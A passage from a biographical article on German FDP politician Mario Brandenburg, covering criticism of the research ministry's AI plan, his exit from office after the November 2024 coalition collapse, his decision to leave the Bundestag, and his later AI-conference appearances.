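It also called for researchers to identify and assess specific risks case by case. This suits a tutoring program in schools, for example, because researchers can compare the results of pupils who use it with those of pupils who don't. The approach works less well for rare but very severe harm, because there are few cases to study until the damage has happened, and someone has to decide on precautions without that evidence.

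The plan's description of ChatGPT is also inconsistent. The ministry called it a system developed for specific purposes, but a few paragraphs earlier had singled out its wide range of possible uses. This matters because rules based on use are hard to apply to general-purpose models, which was also a problem for the 2021 motion.

The ministry also wrote that generative systems rely heavily on statistics and do not use "genuine" AI methods, and it saw great potential in combining the two. This distinction is odd, since most researchers consider learning from data central to AI. It may reflect the strength of German research in older approaches based on logic and explicit knowledge.

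### November 2024

On 6 November 2024, after months of argument over the budget, Chancellor Olaf Scholz (SPD) dismissed his finance minister, the FDP leader Christian Lindner. The next day, President Frank-Walter Steinmeier formally dismissed Lindner, the justice minister Marco Buschmann and Stark-Watzinger (Bundespräsident, *Entlassung und Ernennung von Ministerinnen und Ministern der Bundesregierung*, 2024). Cem Özdemir of the Greens took over the research ministry and remained agriculture minister (Das Parlament, 2024).

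Brandenburg's time in office ended with Stark-Watzinger's, because a Parliamentary State Secretary always leaves office when the minister does. His official title, state secretary "bei der Bundesministerin" ("to the Federal Minister"), reflects this tie. When the minister changes, the successor can choose a new Parliamentary State Secretary. Career state secretaries such as Pirscher, however, do not lose their posts automatically.

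The rule required him to leave at once, but he is unlikely to have stayed without it. Table.Media's *Beauftragte, Bevollmächtigte und Koordinatoren der Bundesregierung* (2025), a list of the government's commissioners, shows that FDP politicians also gave up commissioner roles in the transport ministry that month, although the minister, Volker Wissing, remained in office. Till Mansmann, an FDP member of parliament who was the research ministry's commissioner for green hydrogen, left as well. In May 2025 the list still showed no successor to Brandenburg as transfer commissioner.

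After the coalition ended, he said in the interview with Das Parlament that individuals had failed to get on, and that the combination of parties was not the problem. He thought the government had carried out a respectable share of its plans, but that its conduct had made it look bad and had also harmed democracy. He did not rule out another such coalition. The same three parties had governed together for years in his home state of Rhineland-Palatinate.

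### Leaving the Bundestag

Brandenburg was an ordinary member of parliament again for the last few months of the term. He had announced about half a year before the coalition collapsed that he would not stand again. Das Parlament dates that decision to May 2024, while other accounts give April.

In the election of 23 February 2025, the FDP fell below five percent and lost all its seats. Brandenburg was not a candidate, so he would have left the Bundestag whatever the result. He stayed a member until the new Bundestag convened, which it had to do by 25 March, according to Das Parlament.

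He was one of 147 members who did not seek re-election, 16 of them from the FDP. The constituency of Südpfalz lost much of its representation in Berlin because, of the five candidates from there who had entered parliament in 2017, Brandenburg, Thomas Hitschler (SPD) and Tobias Lindner (Greens) stepped down.

His reasons were mostly personal. He said that by the end he would have spent a quarter of his life in the Bundestag, a long time for something he had never planned. He had a wife and two daughters in the Palatinate, did not much like Berlin, and found it hard to stay in any job for more than four or five years. When the interviewer asked whether he was running away from the crisis and the FDP's poor poll ratings, he replied that the opposite was true, and that people who believe nothing works without them usually produce bad results.

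He therefore favoured term limits, which he called a remedy for the "clogging of the system". He promised to support the FDP's new candidate in his constituency, who he said had a different fire and different goals. There is a good case for such turnover in a parliament where some members stay for three decades, but it also means losing technical expertise. After the AI study commission's two years of work, each parliamentary group had someone who knew the subject, and Brandenburg was one of those people in the FDP.

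The interview also mentions a large picture that hung in his parliamentary office, showing a head with buildings growing out of it. His staff had made it by asking an AI image generator to paint "blue bowel movement". They had invented the phrase to make fun of the machine, "but then it surprised us," he said.

### Since then

As his next step, Brandenburg could imagine founding a company, returning to SAP or working in European politics. He was also tempted by a master's course in wine, sustainability and sales at the wine campus in Neustadt, near his home. First he wanted to finish his term properly, look after his staff and perhaps take a family holiday.

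He kept a link with the AI field after leaving office. The Rise of AI conference lists him as a speaker and as "Parl. State Secretary (ret)", so the entry dates from after November 2024. It also lists him as a current member of the Bundestag, which would date it to before late March 2025 unless the organisers reused an older text. It gives no new employer. A speaker page for AIDAQ, another Berlin event, reproduces his BMBF biography and describes him as a serving state secretary, so it probably dates from his time in office.
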